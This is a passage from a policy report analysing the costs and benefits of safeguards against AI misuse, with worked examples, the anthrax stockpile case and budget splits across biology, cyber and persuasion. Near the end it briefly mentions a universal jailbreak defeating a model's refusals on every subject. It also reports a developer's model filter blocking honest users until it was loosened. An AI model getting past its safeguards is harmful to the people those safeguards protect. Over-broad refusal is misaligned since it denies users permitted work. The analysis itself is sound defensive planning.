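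In October 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, published a report of this kind by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger. They asked what must be true for measures against AI risks to be worth their cost. According to Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), they used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to construct AI scenarios costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. Even the largest would fall well short of a national catastrophe.

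With losses in that range, a planner can express the break-even point as a frequency. A measure that costs $100 million a year and halves the damage pays for itself if there would otherwise be a $1 billion incident every five years, or a $10 billion incident every 50 years. People usually find it easier to judge whether such frequencies are plausible than to estimate a probability from scratch.

In 2026, RAND applied the method to a $10 billion national research programme on trustworthy AI. The study tested whether such an investment could be justified under various assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026).

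Anterola and colleagues estimate the cybercrime harm from public access to one very capable model at $67.9 billion a year. If such a research programme prevented 5% of that harm, it would save $3.4 billion a year and repay $10 billion in about three years. At their low estimate of $13.6 billion a year, repayment would take almost 15 years, and the findings might be out of date long before then.

L has no accepted price for persuasion, but a planner can calculate what the safeguard costs per person protected. Suppose a team that removes fake accounts costs $20 million a year and keeps their posts from reaching 40 million people. The government then only has to decide whether keeping those posts from one person is worth 50 cents.

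Break-even analysis doesn't settle a dispute when the break-even point falls between the values people believe. Suppose safeguards are worth their cost only if AI raises the epidemic risk to at least 1% a year. Someone who accepts the institute's first estimate of 1.5% will want to fund them, while someone who thinks the risk is still 0.3% will not. They can still use the analysis to see that the annual risk is the number they need to argue about.

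### Minimax regret

Another approach does without probabilities altogether. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the world that came about. The minimax regret rule finds the largest regret each option could produce and picks the option for which this is smallest. Applied to the influenza example, it gives these results:

| Choice | Total cost if the danger is real | Total cost if it isn't | Largest regret |
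|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $13.5 billion | $0 | $9.15 billion |
| Basic version | $5.9 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.55 billion |
| Full version | $4.35 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |

If the danger is real, the full version is best, and choosing the basic one leaves the planner $1.55 billion worse off. If the danger isn't real, the planner wastes $0.5 billion on the basic version or $3 billion on the full one. A planner following the rule therefore chooses the basic version.

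The rule's main weakness is that it picks the same version however unlikely the danger is. If p were 1%, doing nothing would cost an expected $0.14 billion, compared with $0.55 billion for the basic version. The rule is also sensitive to L. If the loss were ten times larger, the basic version's largest regret would be $38 billion, and the rule would switch to the full version. Someone can therefore decide the result by adding one extreme scenario to the table, without arguing that the scenario is likely. Regret also depends on which options are on the list, so adding an option that nobody chooses can change the recommendation.

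A looser version of the idea is common in security planning. *Consequence Prevention* (Jackson, 2008), a RAND brief on terrorism, recommends combining measures that stop attacks with measures that limit the damage, and favouring those that perform well across a range of possible futures. Hospital backups would do well by this standard because they help whether the disruption comes from an AI-assisted novice, a professional gang or a faulty software update.

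### Precautionary rules

A precautionary rule requires safeguards until someone shows that they are unnecessary, so in the influenza example it would require the full version. OpenAI followed a rule like this in August 2026, when it tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. Interest in such rules has spread. According to the online magazine AI Frontiers, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, even relatively laissez-faire people in the US government and think tanks began to consider requiring developers to get approval before releasing their most advanced models.

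Precaution makes most sense when the harm would be irreversible and the delay short. For example, a developer that pauses for a month to test a model may lose a month of sales, but it avoids publishing dangerous weights that it could never take back. Precaution makes less sense when nobody has said what evidence would end the restriction. No test can prove that a model is harmless in every situation, so the restriction could last indefinitely.

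Safety cases avoid this difficulty. The developer still has to make the argument, but only has to show that the risk is below a stated limit, which is usually above zero. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes one kind of case for models that lack the dangerous ability and another for models that have it but are well guarded. A regulator that accepted either kind would still be applying precaution, but developers would know how to satisfy it.

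Opponents think such rules ignore what society gives up. In a paper on state and local AI laws in the United States, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls for restraint because of the laws' opportunity costs, meaning the benefits people miss. CNAS quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that an overly restrictive approach "would mean paralyzing one of the most promising technologies" in generations. These costs are real and belong in C, where a planner can compare them with the harm a safeguard prevents. A general claim that regulation is costly can't show that a particular safeguard fails the test.

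### Can a large enough loss justify anything?

All of these methods work poorly when someone proposes an enormous L. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A restriction that cost the world $1 trillion and prevented a tenth of that loss would break even if the probability of the catastrophe were about 1 in 8,000. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented event is 1 in 8,000 or 1 in 800,000, so almost any restriction could pass such a test.

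People can use the same argument to remove safeguards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists have invoked an arms race and speculative existential risks to discard the strict safety thresholds of the nuclear age. If losing the race would be a catastrophe, anything that slows the developer down looks unacceptable, however dangerous the product is.

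One reply is to count extreme harms on both sides. Let q be the chance that the safeguard itself leads to a loss as large as L, for instance because it holds back a vaccine or keeps a tool from defenders. The safeguard is then worth adopting only if peL − qL is greater than C, or equivalently:

**pe − q > C/L**

As L grows, C/L shrinks towards zero, and the test comes to depend on whether the safeguard prevents more disasters than it causes. Suppose p is 1% and the safeguard prevents a tenth of the loss, so pe is 0.1%. If q is 0.2%, the safeguard fails the test however large L is. The reply is limited because q is as hard to estimate as p, and opponents of a safeguard can exaggerate q as easily as supporters can exaggerate p.

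Planners can also use insurers' estimates to bound L. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. For terrorism, insurers receive a detailed scenario, such as a bomb that spreads contamination, and estimate the property damage, lost business and workers' compensation claims. Such estimates would set only a floor for L because they would leave out uninsured losses, and they wouldn't measure how likely the scenario is.

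What people can afford limits spending, and the value of a statistical life becomes unreliable when the risk is large. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* uses $10 million a life to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head. Spread over two decades, that value could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. The paper compares this with the roughly 4% of GDP that the United States in effect gave up during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Its estimate covers catastrophic risks from advanced AI in general, so only part of the 5% would go on misuse.

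The calculation also depends on whether the money would achieve anything. If e is zero, a safeguard isn't worth funding, however large L is. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that the right amount to spend was zero in about a third of the scenarios in the research, either because the risk was negligible or because efforts to reduce it would not work.

Before acting on any of these numbers, a planner can vary them and see whether the decision changes. Some decisions depend very little on the most disputed input. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that needs more computing power for safety research and can take it from customers or from work on more capable models. The threshold that determines which loss is smaller was the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed was 75% or 25%.

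In the influenza example, the basic version is the best choice for any probability p between about 6% and 62%, so two advisers who put the chance at 10% and 50% would recommend the same safeguard. If the loss L were ten times larger, the range would fall to 0.6% to 6%, and both would recommend the full version. A better estimate of the loss would therefore help the planner more than another survey about the probability.

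## Choosing what to build now and what to keep in reserve

The cost-loss rule assumes that a planner must adopt a safeguard today or never. In practice, planners can often wait a year, and by then they may know more about how fast the danger is growing. Waiting avoids spending money on a safeguard that turns out to be useless, but people may suffer permanent harm in the meantime.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

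Economists studied this problem for land before anyone applied it to AI. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it untouched. A government that preserves the land can still develop it later, but it can't restore a wilderness it has built over. Preservation is worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests, because the government stays free to act on what it learns. This extra worth, called option value, exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

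The same reasoning favours acting early against AI misuse when the harm would be permanent, as it can be once a developer publishes a model's weights.

Money can be just as hard to get back. *The Options Approach to Capital Investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) gives the example of a steel plant. A company that regrets building one can sell it only to other steelmakers, who face the same weak market and won't pay much.

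Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, calculates the value of waiting in a simple example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10% interest, a factory built today is worth $300 more than it costs, so by the usual rule the company should build it. But a company that waits a year and builds only if the price rises can expect a gain of $386 in today's money, so the freedom to wait is worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the company should build at once, because by waiting it would lose more in missed sales than it gained from knowing the price.

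Uncertainty can also be a reason to invest sooner. Dixit and Pindyck recommend speeding up investments, such as research, that reveal information or make later choices possible. A trial of how much a model helps novices in a laboratory would be one such investment.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) models both kinds of irreversibility together. Money spent on pollution controls can't be recovered, which favours waiting, but the controls also prevent permanent damage, a "sunk benefit" that favours acting now. In Pindyck's numerical example, a country can end emissions of 300,000 tons a year for $2 billion, but doesn't know how harmful the pollutant will be. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it should act once each ton in the environment does $16 of damage a year. That threshold rises to $32 with moderate uncertainty and to about $60 with twice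 as much. If the pollutant never broke down, instead of fading by 2% a year, Pindyck's formula would lower the $32 threshold to about $21.

Planners can't apply these multiples to AI misuse, because Pindyck's damage estimate changes gradually, while an epidemic or a large cyberattack arrives all at once. But the effects still work in the same direction, so a planner should want more evidence before acting when the spending can't be recovered, and less when the harm would be permanent.

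### A two-year example

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and prevents all the harm. If the danger is real, an unprotected society loses $150 million in year one and $200 million in year two. The chance today that the danger is real is p, and everyone learns whether it is at the end of year one.

If the planner has to build now or never, doing nothing costs an expected 350p. Building is cheaper when p is above 100/350, or about 0.29.

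A planner who waits pays nothing if the danger turns out not to be real. If it is real, society loses 150 in year one, then spends 100 on the safeguard and avoids the year-two loss. If p is the probability that the danger is real, waiting costs an expected 250p, and building now for 100 is better only when p is above 0.40. At a p of 0.30, waiting costs an expected 75, so the option to wait is worth 25.

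| Situation | Cost of building now | Cost of not building now | Build now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now or never | 100 | 350p | 0.29 |
| The planner can wait | 100 | 250p | 0.40 |
| The planner can wait, and recovers 50 if the danger is false | 50 + 50p | 250p | 0.25 |
| The planner can wait, recovers nothing, and the year-one loss is 900 | 100 | 1,000p | 0.10 |

If half the money can be recovered, the threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.25, so a planner can justify a reversible safeguard on much weaker evidence. A very large loss in the first year lowers the threshold by even more, because a planner who waits for proof suffers that loss before the proof arrives.

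The example makes waiting look better than it often is. Planners learn almost nothing about biological risk from a year without an epidemic, and they gain nothing by delaying a decision if they will know no more next year. Trials are worth paying for because they can provide information that waiting does not. When p is 0.30, a test that revealed the truth before year one would cut the expected cost from 75 to 30, so it would be worth up to 45.

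The safeguard in the example also works as soon as someone pays for it. If it took six months to build, society would lose another 100 in year two, and the cost of waiting would rise to 350p, which is no better than never building it.

### How safeguards become locked in

Planners can rarely recover half of what they spent. Once a safeguard has funding, rules or organisations built around it, it is hard to undo or redirect, a problem known as lock-in.

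Some of the difficulty comes from specialised staff and tools. A team that has spent two years on a filter for virology questions can't easily switch to finding fake accounts, and Pindyck points out that hiring, training and firing are expensive enough to make even investment in workers partly irreversible. Laws can be harder to change. In his environmental model, Pindyck at first gives the government only one chance to set its policy, which he defends as fairly realistic because governments struggle to agree on major rules and seldom revise them.

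Companies that sell a safeguard have a reason to lobby for it, and a government with only one supplier may fear losing that supplier if it stops buying. Refusing can also become a habit within a developer, because reviewers can expect blame for letting a dangerous answer through but little blame for an experiment that never took place. Developers can overcome this habit, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology filter within two months, though it was under pressure from many customer complaints.

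Users who leave because of a restriction may not come back when it ends. Dixit and Pindyck describe a similar pattern in trade. The dollar rose by about 50% between 1980 and 1984, which made foreign goods cheaper for Americans, and foreign companies gradually moved into the US market. By the end of 1987 the dollar had lost nearly all of that gain, but imports didn't fall for another two years. Companies that had paid to enter the market were willing to take temporary losses to stay in it. A laboratory that has rebuilt its software around a rival's model may likewise stay with the rival after the first developer relaxes its filter.

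### The anthrax vaccine stockpile

The US Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve of medicines and equipment for emergencies, is an unusually well-documented case of lock-in. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. This bacterial disease doesn't spread from person to person, but officials feared a much larger attack and had to decide how much vaccine to stockpile.

The New York Times' *How Emergent BioSolutions Put an ‘Extraordinary Burden’ on the U.S.’s Troubled Stockpile* (2021) describes how officials arrived at a figure of 75 million doses for the stockpile. Someone at a meeting couldn't imagine an attack on more than three cities at once. Officials assumed that three cities held 25 million people in total and allowed three doses per person. Two people involved said they had meant the figure as a rough starting point.

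The government soon had evidence that it needed less vaccine. An analysis published in 2007 estimated that prompt antibiotics would cut serious illness by more than 80% after a large outdoor attack, and that adding the vaccine would cut it by only another 4%. A 2010 review recommended spending more on products with many uses, such as ventilators and reusable masks. In 2013, a team of officials concluded that a smaller vaccine stock would be enough, and in 2015 the stockpile's managers recommended buying less.

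The government still bought large quantities of the vaccine. From 2010 to 2018, it spent over $2 billion on the vaccine, more than 40% of a budget that averaged $560 million a year. The supplier, Emergent BioSolutions, charged about $3.35 a dose in 1998 and about $30 by 2021. The company spent an average of $3 million a year on lobbying. According to two former officials, the government increased one order by $100 million after the company said it needed the sales to stay in business.

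Official figures fit this account. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), from the audit office of the US Congress, covers purchases between 2015 and 2021, leaving out COVID-19 relief money:

| Purchases for the stockpile, 2015–2021 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All medical supplies | About $4.8 billion |
| Anthrax and smallpox products | Nearly $3.5 billion |
| Four of those products, which officials prioritised to keep factories running | $1.7 billion |
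| Protective equipment | About $6 million |

In 2015 the government approved a plan to buy tens of millions of N95 masks, but it kept funding other priorities instead, and hospitals ran short of masks when COVID-19 arrived.

Keeping the stock also means replacing it, because the vaccine expires after four years. In 2007, GAO warned that more than $100 million worth of vaccine could go to waste each year. It recommended sharing one inventory with the Defense Department, which vaccinates troops and could use the oldest doses first. Purchases from Emergent have continued. Quiver Quantitative reports a $30 million order for the company's newer anthrax vaccine, with deliveries planned up to March 2026.

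Emergent argues that the commercial market is too small to support production, so the country would lose its ability to make the vaccine if the government stopped buying it. This is a reasonable argument for paying to keep a production line working, since a closed factory is hard to reopen, but that needn't mean stockpiling 75 million doses.

Officials learned several times that they could buy less anthrax vaccine but were unable to act on it. That was a clearer failure than holding some vaccine, since the absence of a large anthrax attack doesn't prove that holding it was a mistake. A planner who counts on adjusting a safeguard later should ask who will lose money or influence from the change.

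### Sunset clauses, modular design and standby capacity

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. In the two-year example, suppose a temporary restriction costs 20 a year and prevents all of the year-one harm. A planner could adopt it for a year, then build the permanent safeguard only if the danger is real. At a p of 0.30, this plan has an expected cost of 50, compared with 75 for waiting unprotected. The plan's expected cost rises to 176 if the restriction would remain for ten years even when the danger is false.

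A sunset clause can make people hesitate to invest in complying with a rule that may disappear. A DNA supplier, for instance, has little reason to buy good screening software if the law requiring it could lapse next year. Pindyck argues that stability and credibility may encourage investment more than tax incentives do. US officials told GAO that they keep their stockpile recommendations steady because manufacturers need consistency. Legislators might also fail to agree on renewing the rule just as the danger was growing.

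Modular design means building a safeguard from parts that can be replaced separately. If a developer has one filter for biology and another for cyber, it can relax either without changing the other. In medicine, the 2010 stockpile review favoured "plug and play" platforms that can produce vaccines for a range of outbreaks. Modular designs usually cost more at the start, and a general platform may protect less well against a given disease than a product made for it. A government that has only a platform also has no doses to hand out on the day of an attack.

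Standby capacity can shorten that delay. The government pays a supplier to stay ready and buys the full safeguard only if it is needed. In the version of the example where the safeguard takes six months to build, suppose a fee of 10 lets the planner have it immediately in year two. The expected cost is then 10 + 250p, which makes standby the best choice when p is between 0.10 and 0.36. If the supplier has only a 50% chance of delivering on time, the range shrinks to between 0.20 and 0.30.

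Suppliers paid to keep capacity in reserve sometimes fail to deliver it. Before COVID-19 vaccine production began, Emergent had a $163 million federal contract to prepare a factory for high volumes, but the company was not ready, according to MassDevice's summary of another New York Times investigation. *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*, from KFF Health News, describes a report by House Democrats that attributes the destruction of nearly 400 million doses to poor quality control. The company also collected tens of millions of dollars for keeping production lines at two other facilities largely idle, according to the NZ Herald. A government that pays for standby capacity should test it, perhaps by ordering a small batch every year, and should count the tests as part of the price.

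Someone also has to decide when to call on the reserve. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public register in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans before a crisis. Each plan would name the event that triggers action, the action and the resources set aside for it. Companies might have to post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Mengesha accepts that badly set triggers can cause repeated false alarms, which damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, or can be too insensitive and let harm build up unnoticed.

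### Resilience or restriction

Some safeguards, such as hospital backups, are useful even if the forecast is wrong, whereas a filter on virology questions achieves little if models turn out not to help attackers. Jackson argues that countries should expect AI accidents to recur, and that even a modest advantage in coping with them could compound over the years into a decisive one.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner wants governments to concentrate on this kind of resilience. She agrees that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them and that society isn't ready, but she rejects the conclusion that nonproliferation is the only answer. Nonproliferation here means a lasting effort to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and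 restricting what models will do.

Toner's argument depends on the difference between the best model at any moment and a fixed level of ability. The best model costs more to train each year, so a government can keep track of the few companies able to build one. But an attacker needs only a model good enough to help with a particular attack, and the cost of reproducing that ability falls quickly. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. To keep the ability from everyone, a government would have to watch more and more ordinary computers, with less and less success. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs so little uranium that anyone with a large enough plot of land falls under suspicion.

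Toner would instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the point when anyone can get one. During that time, governments could get the best models into defensive software, invest in treatments that work against many viruses, and help power and water companies improve their security.

Sytsma's economic model for RAND leads to a similar conclusion. In it, each group or person compares what an AI ability is worth to them with what it costs to acquire. As the cost falls, more of them want access, and the gap grows between that number and the number the authorities will tolerate. Enforcement can eventually become unsustainable, even if the policy never changes.

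A control that makes the ability more expensive delays when each buyer can afford it. If the cost fell tenfold every year (an invented rate), a control that doubled the cost would delay each buyer by less than four months, and one that raised it tenfold would delay them by a year.

Supporters of restrictions reply that such delays are valuable, and Toner and Sytsma agree. Toner wants companies to continue to keep their newest models private for months or years before equivalents become openly available. Sytsma suggests enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of people to monitor rises, and would use the time gained to control the other things an attacker needs. In biology, these might include synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment, which may stay scarce after the models have spread. Both disagree with people who hope to restrict access indefinitely.

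The case for restriction is stronger if the buffer is short. SecureBio estimates that models with published weights are about four months behind, which would be too little time to replace a hospital's old software, let alone develop a vaccine platform. A government in that position has to either start work based on a forecast, before the dangerous ability appears, or use restrictions to lengthen the buffer. Toner concedes that if AI advances very quickly, adaptation may not be enough to avoid catastrophe.

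Resilience is also hard to fund. Mengesha notes that its benefits are spread across society while the burden falls on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity, so everyone has a reason to leave it to someone else. A developer may find it easier to restrict its own model than to pay for better hospital networks. If governments and foundations don't pay for resilience, society could end up relying mostly on restrictions by default.

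### Which safeguards to build first

A planner can rank safeguards by how easy they are to undo and by how much good they would do if AI's dangerous abilities grew slowly. The ranks in this table are rough judgements about a typical version of each safeguard, where 1 is the easiest to undo or the most valuable.

| Safeguard | Ease of undoing | Value if the danger grows slowly | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
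| Patching software and keeping offline backups | 5 | 1 | The money is gone, but ordinary hackers and faults are a constant problem |
| Disease monitoring and indoor air cleaning | 6 | 2 | Equipment is hard to resell but helps against natural outbreaks |
| Monitoring accounts for misuse | 3 | 3 | A developer can scale it back, and it also catches ordinary fraud |
| A law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders | 7 | 4 | Legislators must act to remove it, but it also covers attackers who don't use AI |
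| Identity checks for advanced features | 4 | 5 | Users who left may not return, though the checks deter some fraud |
| A large stockpile of vaccine against one disease | 8 | 6 | Doses expire, and the supplier has a reason to lobby for more |
| Filters on a model's answers | 2 | 7 | A developer can relax them quickly, but they block honest users |
| Holding back a model's weights | 1 | 8 | The developer can publish at any time, but outside researchers lose a useful tool meanwhile |

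Patching and air cleaning are hard to undo, but few people would want to. A government can start on them now even if it doubts the forecast, as long as the ordinary benefits cover a good part of the cost.

Filters and unpublished weights do little good if AI capabilities grow slowly, so a developer has less reason to use them before there are signs of danger. They suit the period just after tests suggest a new ability, when a developer needs protection it can add quickly and remove later. The developer still has to build a good filter in advance, or it may have to block as broadly as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5.

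A large stockpile against a single disease ranks poorly on both measures. A government worried about one pathogen could instead buy enough vaccine for emergency workers and pay for tested standby capacity to make more. It would accept some delay in protecting everyone else. That delay is easier to justify for anthrax, where antibiotics provide most of the protection, than for a contagious virus with no treatment.

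## Dividing a limited budget across the three domains

A government or foundation with a fixed budget has to compare domains, because a million dollars spent on DNA screening can't also pay for patching hospital software.

The standard rule in economics is to move money between domains until the last dollar spent in each prevents the same expected harm. If the last million dollars prevents $5 million of harm in biology and $3 million in cyber, moving a million from cyber to biology prevents roughly $2 million more harm. The gap then narrows, because planners tend to buy the most effective safeguards first and each further million achieves less. A domain should get nothing if even its first dollar would prevent less harm than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

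Following the rule often means not funding the worst danger first. Biology may be the worst danger, but the next million may be better spent elsewhere if governments have already paid for the most effective biological safeguards. Equal shares are right only if the domains have similar losses and similarly effective safeguards.

### A worked example

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a planner has 10 units of money. Without any spending, the forecast yearly losses are 40 from biology, 30 from cyber and 5 from persuasion. Spending x units in a domain leaves a share e^(−x/2) of its loss, where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Each unit spent in a domain removes about 39% of its remaining loss.

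The first unit would prevent a loss of 15.7 in biology, 11.8 in cyber or 2.0 in persuasion, so it goes to biology. A second unit in biology would prevent only 9.5, so the next one goes to cyber. A planner who continues this way splits the first nine units between biology and cyber and gives the tenth to persuasion.

If the planner can split units, there is an exact answer. A small extra sum prevents harm at a rate of half the loss that remains in its domain, so the last bit of money does equal good everywhere when the remaining losses are equal. Call that remaining loss r:

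**r = (40 × 30 × 5)^(1/3) × e^(−10/6) ≈ 3.4**

A domain with a forecast loss of L gets 2 × ln(L/r) units, where ln is the natural logarithm. Biology gets 4.9 units, cyber 4.3 and persuasion 0.8, which leaves a total loss of 10.3.

If the forecast for persuasion was wrong and its true loss is 20, the same split leaves a loss of 20.6, while the best split would have left 16.3. The table compares this split with three others by regret, the difference between the loss a split leaves and the loss the best split would leave. Regrets are calculated before rounding.

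| Units for biology, cyber and persuasion | Loss left if persuasion is 5 | Regret | Loss left if persuasion is 20 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the forecast: 4.9, 4.3, 0.8 | 10.3 | 0 | 20.6 | 4.2 |
| Hedged: 4.4, 3.8, 1.8 | 11.0 | 0.7 | 17.1 | 0.7 |
| Equal: 3.3 each | 14.2 | 3.9 | 17.0 | 0.7 |
| Everything on biology: 10, 0, 0 | 35.3 | 25.0 | 50.3 | 33.9 |

The hedged split is close to the best choice in both worlds, though it is not the best in either. Similarly, Harrison and Van Mieghem (1999) found in *Multi-Resource Investment Strategies* that a company facing uncertain demand should typically build an unbalanced mix of factory capacity that would never be optimal if it knew the demand.

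Hedging adds little loss if the forecast is right, because the planner starts from a split where the last bit of money does equal good in every domain. Moving a little money gains almost as much in one domain as it loses in the others. Moving a full unit to persuasion adds 0.7 to the total loss if the forecast is right. If persuasion's loss is actually 20, persuasion has four times as much loss left as either other domain, and the extra unit saves 3.5.

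Whether to hedge still depends on how likely the error is. The hedged split is optimal for a planner who sees a 40% chance that persuasion's loss is 20, and it beats the unhedged split whenever that chance is above about 16%. At 5%, the unhedged split does better on average. If the forecast loss of 5 is already an average that allows for the worse case, hedging counts the same risk twice.

A fourfold underestimate of biology or cyber would also produce a regret of 4.2, because the original split leaves the same loss in each domain. A planner should therefore give less weight to a domain's size and hedge towards the one whose forecast could be off by the largest factor. That could be persuasion, which has no reliable damage estimate. But the biology estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, so a real planner might need to hedge towards biology too.

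Real planners would also struggle to fill in the numbers. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel for the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. One category combined cyberattacks with weapons, including biological ones. The panel gave it a 21% chance, falling to 12% if companies and governments took cost-effective measures. Planners can't use the combined figure to divide money between cyber and biology, and because the survey didn't include the cost of the measures, they can't convert the nine-point drop into harm prevented per dollar.

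### When forecasts fail together

The example has an error in only one domain, but one jump in general AI ability could make models better at hacking, virology and argument all at once. Saeri and colleagues note that catastrophes from different AI risks are likely correlated, but they didn't measure how strongly.

Suppose each domain has a 10% chance of a true loss four times the forecast. With the unhedged split, the expected remaining loss is 13.4, whether the errors are independent or shared. If all three domains go wrong together, the remaining loss is 41. The chance of this is 1 in 1,000 if the errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if a single jump in ability causes all of them. With shared errors, a government that spread its money hoping two quiet domains would offset a bad one would be much more exposed than it thought.

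If all three losses are four times the forecast, 4.9, 4.3 and 0.8 is still the best way to split 10 units, but 10 units is too little. A planner who mainly fears a general jump in AI capability should therefore ask for a larger total budget, or for standby capacity that can grow quickly.

The correlation is probably weaker for harm than for test scores, because a more capable model doesn't automatically give a biological attacker practical skill or a propagandist an audience.

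### Shared safeguards

Some safeguards work in more than one domain. A developer that monitors accounts can catch a ransomware gang, someone asking how to grow a dangerous virus, and a propagandist running hundreds of fake profiles. Under the equal-return rule, the planner adds up the harm such a measure prevents in all three domains, so the measure can be worth funding even if it isn't the best buy in any single domain.

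Car makers face a similar choice between specialised and flexible factories. They have to equip a plant one to three years before production starts, and *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility* (Jordan and Graves, 1991) reports that sales forecasts made that early were off by about 40% on average, some too high and others too low. Jordan and Graves simulated ten plants making ten products, with average demand of 100 for each product and capacity of 100 at each plant.

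| What each plant can make | Expected sales |
|---|---|
| One product | 853 |
| Two products, with the plants grouped in five separate pairs | 896 |
| Two products, with all ten plants linked in one chain | 950 |
| All ten products | 954 |

In the chain, plant 1 makes products A and J, plant 2 makes B and A, plant 3 makes C and B, and so on. If demand for A rises, plant 2 can make more A while plant 3 takes over some of B, and the extra work passes along until it reaches a plant with spare capacity. The company gets almost all the benefit of complete flexibility by adding 10 product lines instead of 90.

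A developer could organise its misuse investigators in the same way. One team would learn biology and cyber, another cyber and persuasion, and a third persuasion and biology. Nobody would have to master all three, but the teams could still shift effort towards the busiest domain.

The benefit of flexible teams shrinks if caseloads rise in all the domains at the same time. Suppose each of three teams can handle 100 suspicious cases a month, and each domain produces 100 on average with a standard deviation of 30. By Jordan and Graves's formula, specialised teams would handle about 264 of the 300 cases. Fully flexible teams would handle 279 if the caseloads were independent, but only 271 if the correlation between domains were 0.5. With perfect correlation they would do no better than specialists, because no team would have time to spare when another was overloaded.

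That formula counts every case as equally important. *Investment Strategies for Flexible Resources* (Van Mieghem, 1998) shows that when profit margins differ, a flexible factory can be worth having even if demand for two products always rises and falls together, because the company can switch its limited capacity to the more profitable product. Similarly, flexible investigators would still be useful in a general surge if they could postpone minor scam cases to work on a suspected biological plot.

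An attacker can also defeat shared safeguards in every domain at once, a weakness that flexible factories mostly lack. A universal jailbreak gets past a model's refusals on every subject, and someone who buys a verified account passes the identity check for all three domains.

Suppose, in the worked example, that account monitoring costs 2 units and cuts the loss in every domain by 40%. With the other 8 units divided optimally, the total loss is 8.6, compared with 10.3 without monitoring. If attackers get around the monitoring entirely, the loss is 14.4. Monitoring is therefore worth buying if the chance of that happening is below about 29%.

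The purchase would also leave less than 0.1 units for safeguards specific to persuasion, so that domain would have almost no protection of its own if the monitoring failed. A planner can reduce this risk by choosing shared measures that fail for different reasons. For instance, offline backups and emergency communications still work after a jailbreak.

### Attackers who move to the weaker domain

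Unlike storms, attackers can look for whatever the defender has neglected. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) models how a defender should divide resources against such an opponent. It starts with sites whose defences are separate, then adds measures such as intelligence and border defence, which protect every site if they succeed. It also considers threats that are partly natural, such as disease, and defenders who don't know which targets the attacker prefers.

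*Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) uses a related model to show that stronger defences can lead an attacker either to give up, because success has become too unlikely, or to try harder to make up for the lower chance. With several targets, the attacker can also move to one with less protection. In one example with a single target, the defender does best by spending one unit on protection against terrorism and nothing on natural disasters. When there is a second target that the attacker finds more attractive, the defender should protect the first target only against natural disasters.

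A planner can include switching in the equal-return rule by counting only the net harm prevented:

**Net harm prevented = harm prevented in the domain × (1 − share of attackers who switch × harm they do elsewhere relative to before)**

Suppose a safeguard prevents $10 million of computer crime a year, but 30% of the criminals it stops turn to scams based on fake messages, where they do half as much damage. The net benefit is $8.5 million. If all of them switched and did as much damage as before, the benefit would be zero.

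How much attackers would switch between domains is unclear. The models treat targets as places, and a terrorist group that can't attack one city may well try another. But the three domains of AI misuse attract different people. A ransomware gang wants money, so better hospital security gives it no reason to make a biological virus. Someone who wants to cause mass deaths would gain little from running fake accounts.

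Cyber and persuasion overlap the most. Many criminals already combine stolen data with deceptive messages, and a government that wants to disrupt a rival's election could hack a party's computers, spread false stories, or do both. A group bent on mass casualties might also weigh a biological attack against one on infrastructure, though the skills are very different. Zhuang and Bier say their model is meant for qualitative insight, and it includes no data on attackers changing targets. A planner therefore has good reason to expect some attackers to move between cyber and persuasion, but not to assume that every attack prevented in biology will reappear elsewhere.

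Switching is a bigger problem within a domain, since an attacker can move from a well-defended hospital to a weaker one, or from a guarded model to one with published weights. This favours measures that protect many targets together. Zhuang and Bier argue that hardening a long list of targets is a poor use of money, but they make an exception for intelligence and border security. Protection against natural events also has an advantage here. For example, cleaner indoor air prevents some seasonal flu, and influenza doesn't switch targets in response to defences.

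### Terrorism funding before Hurricane Katrina

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government increased its grants to police, fire departments and other emergency services. Combined funding for the two programmes that became its largest terrorism grants rose from about $130 million in 2001 to almost $2 billion by 2005, according to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005).

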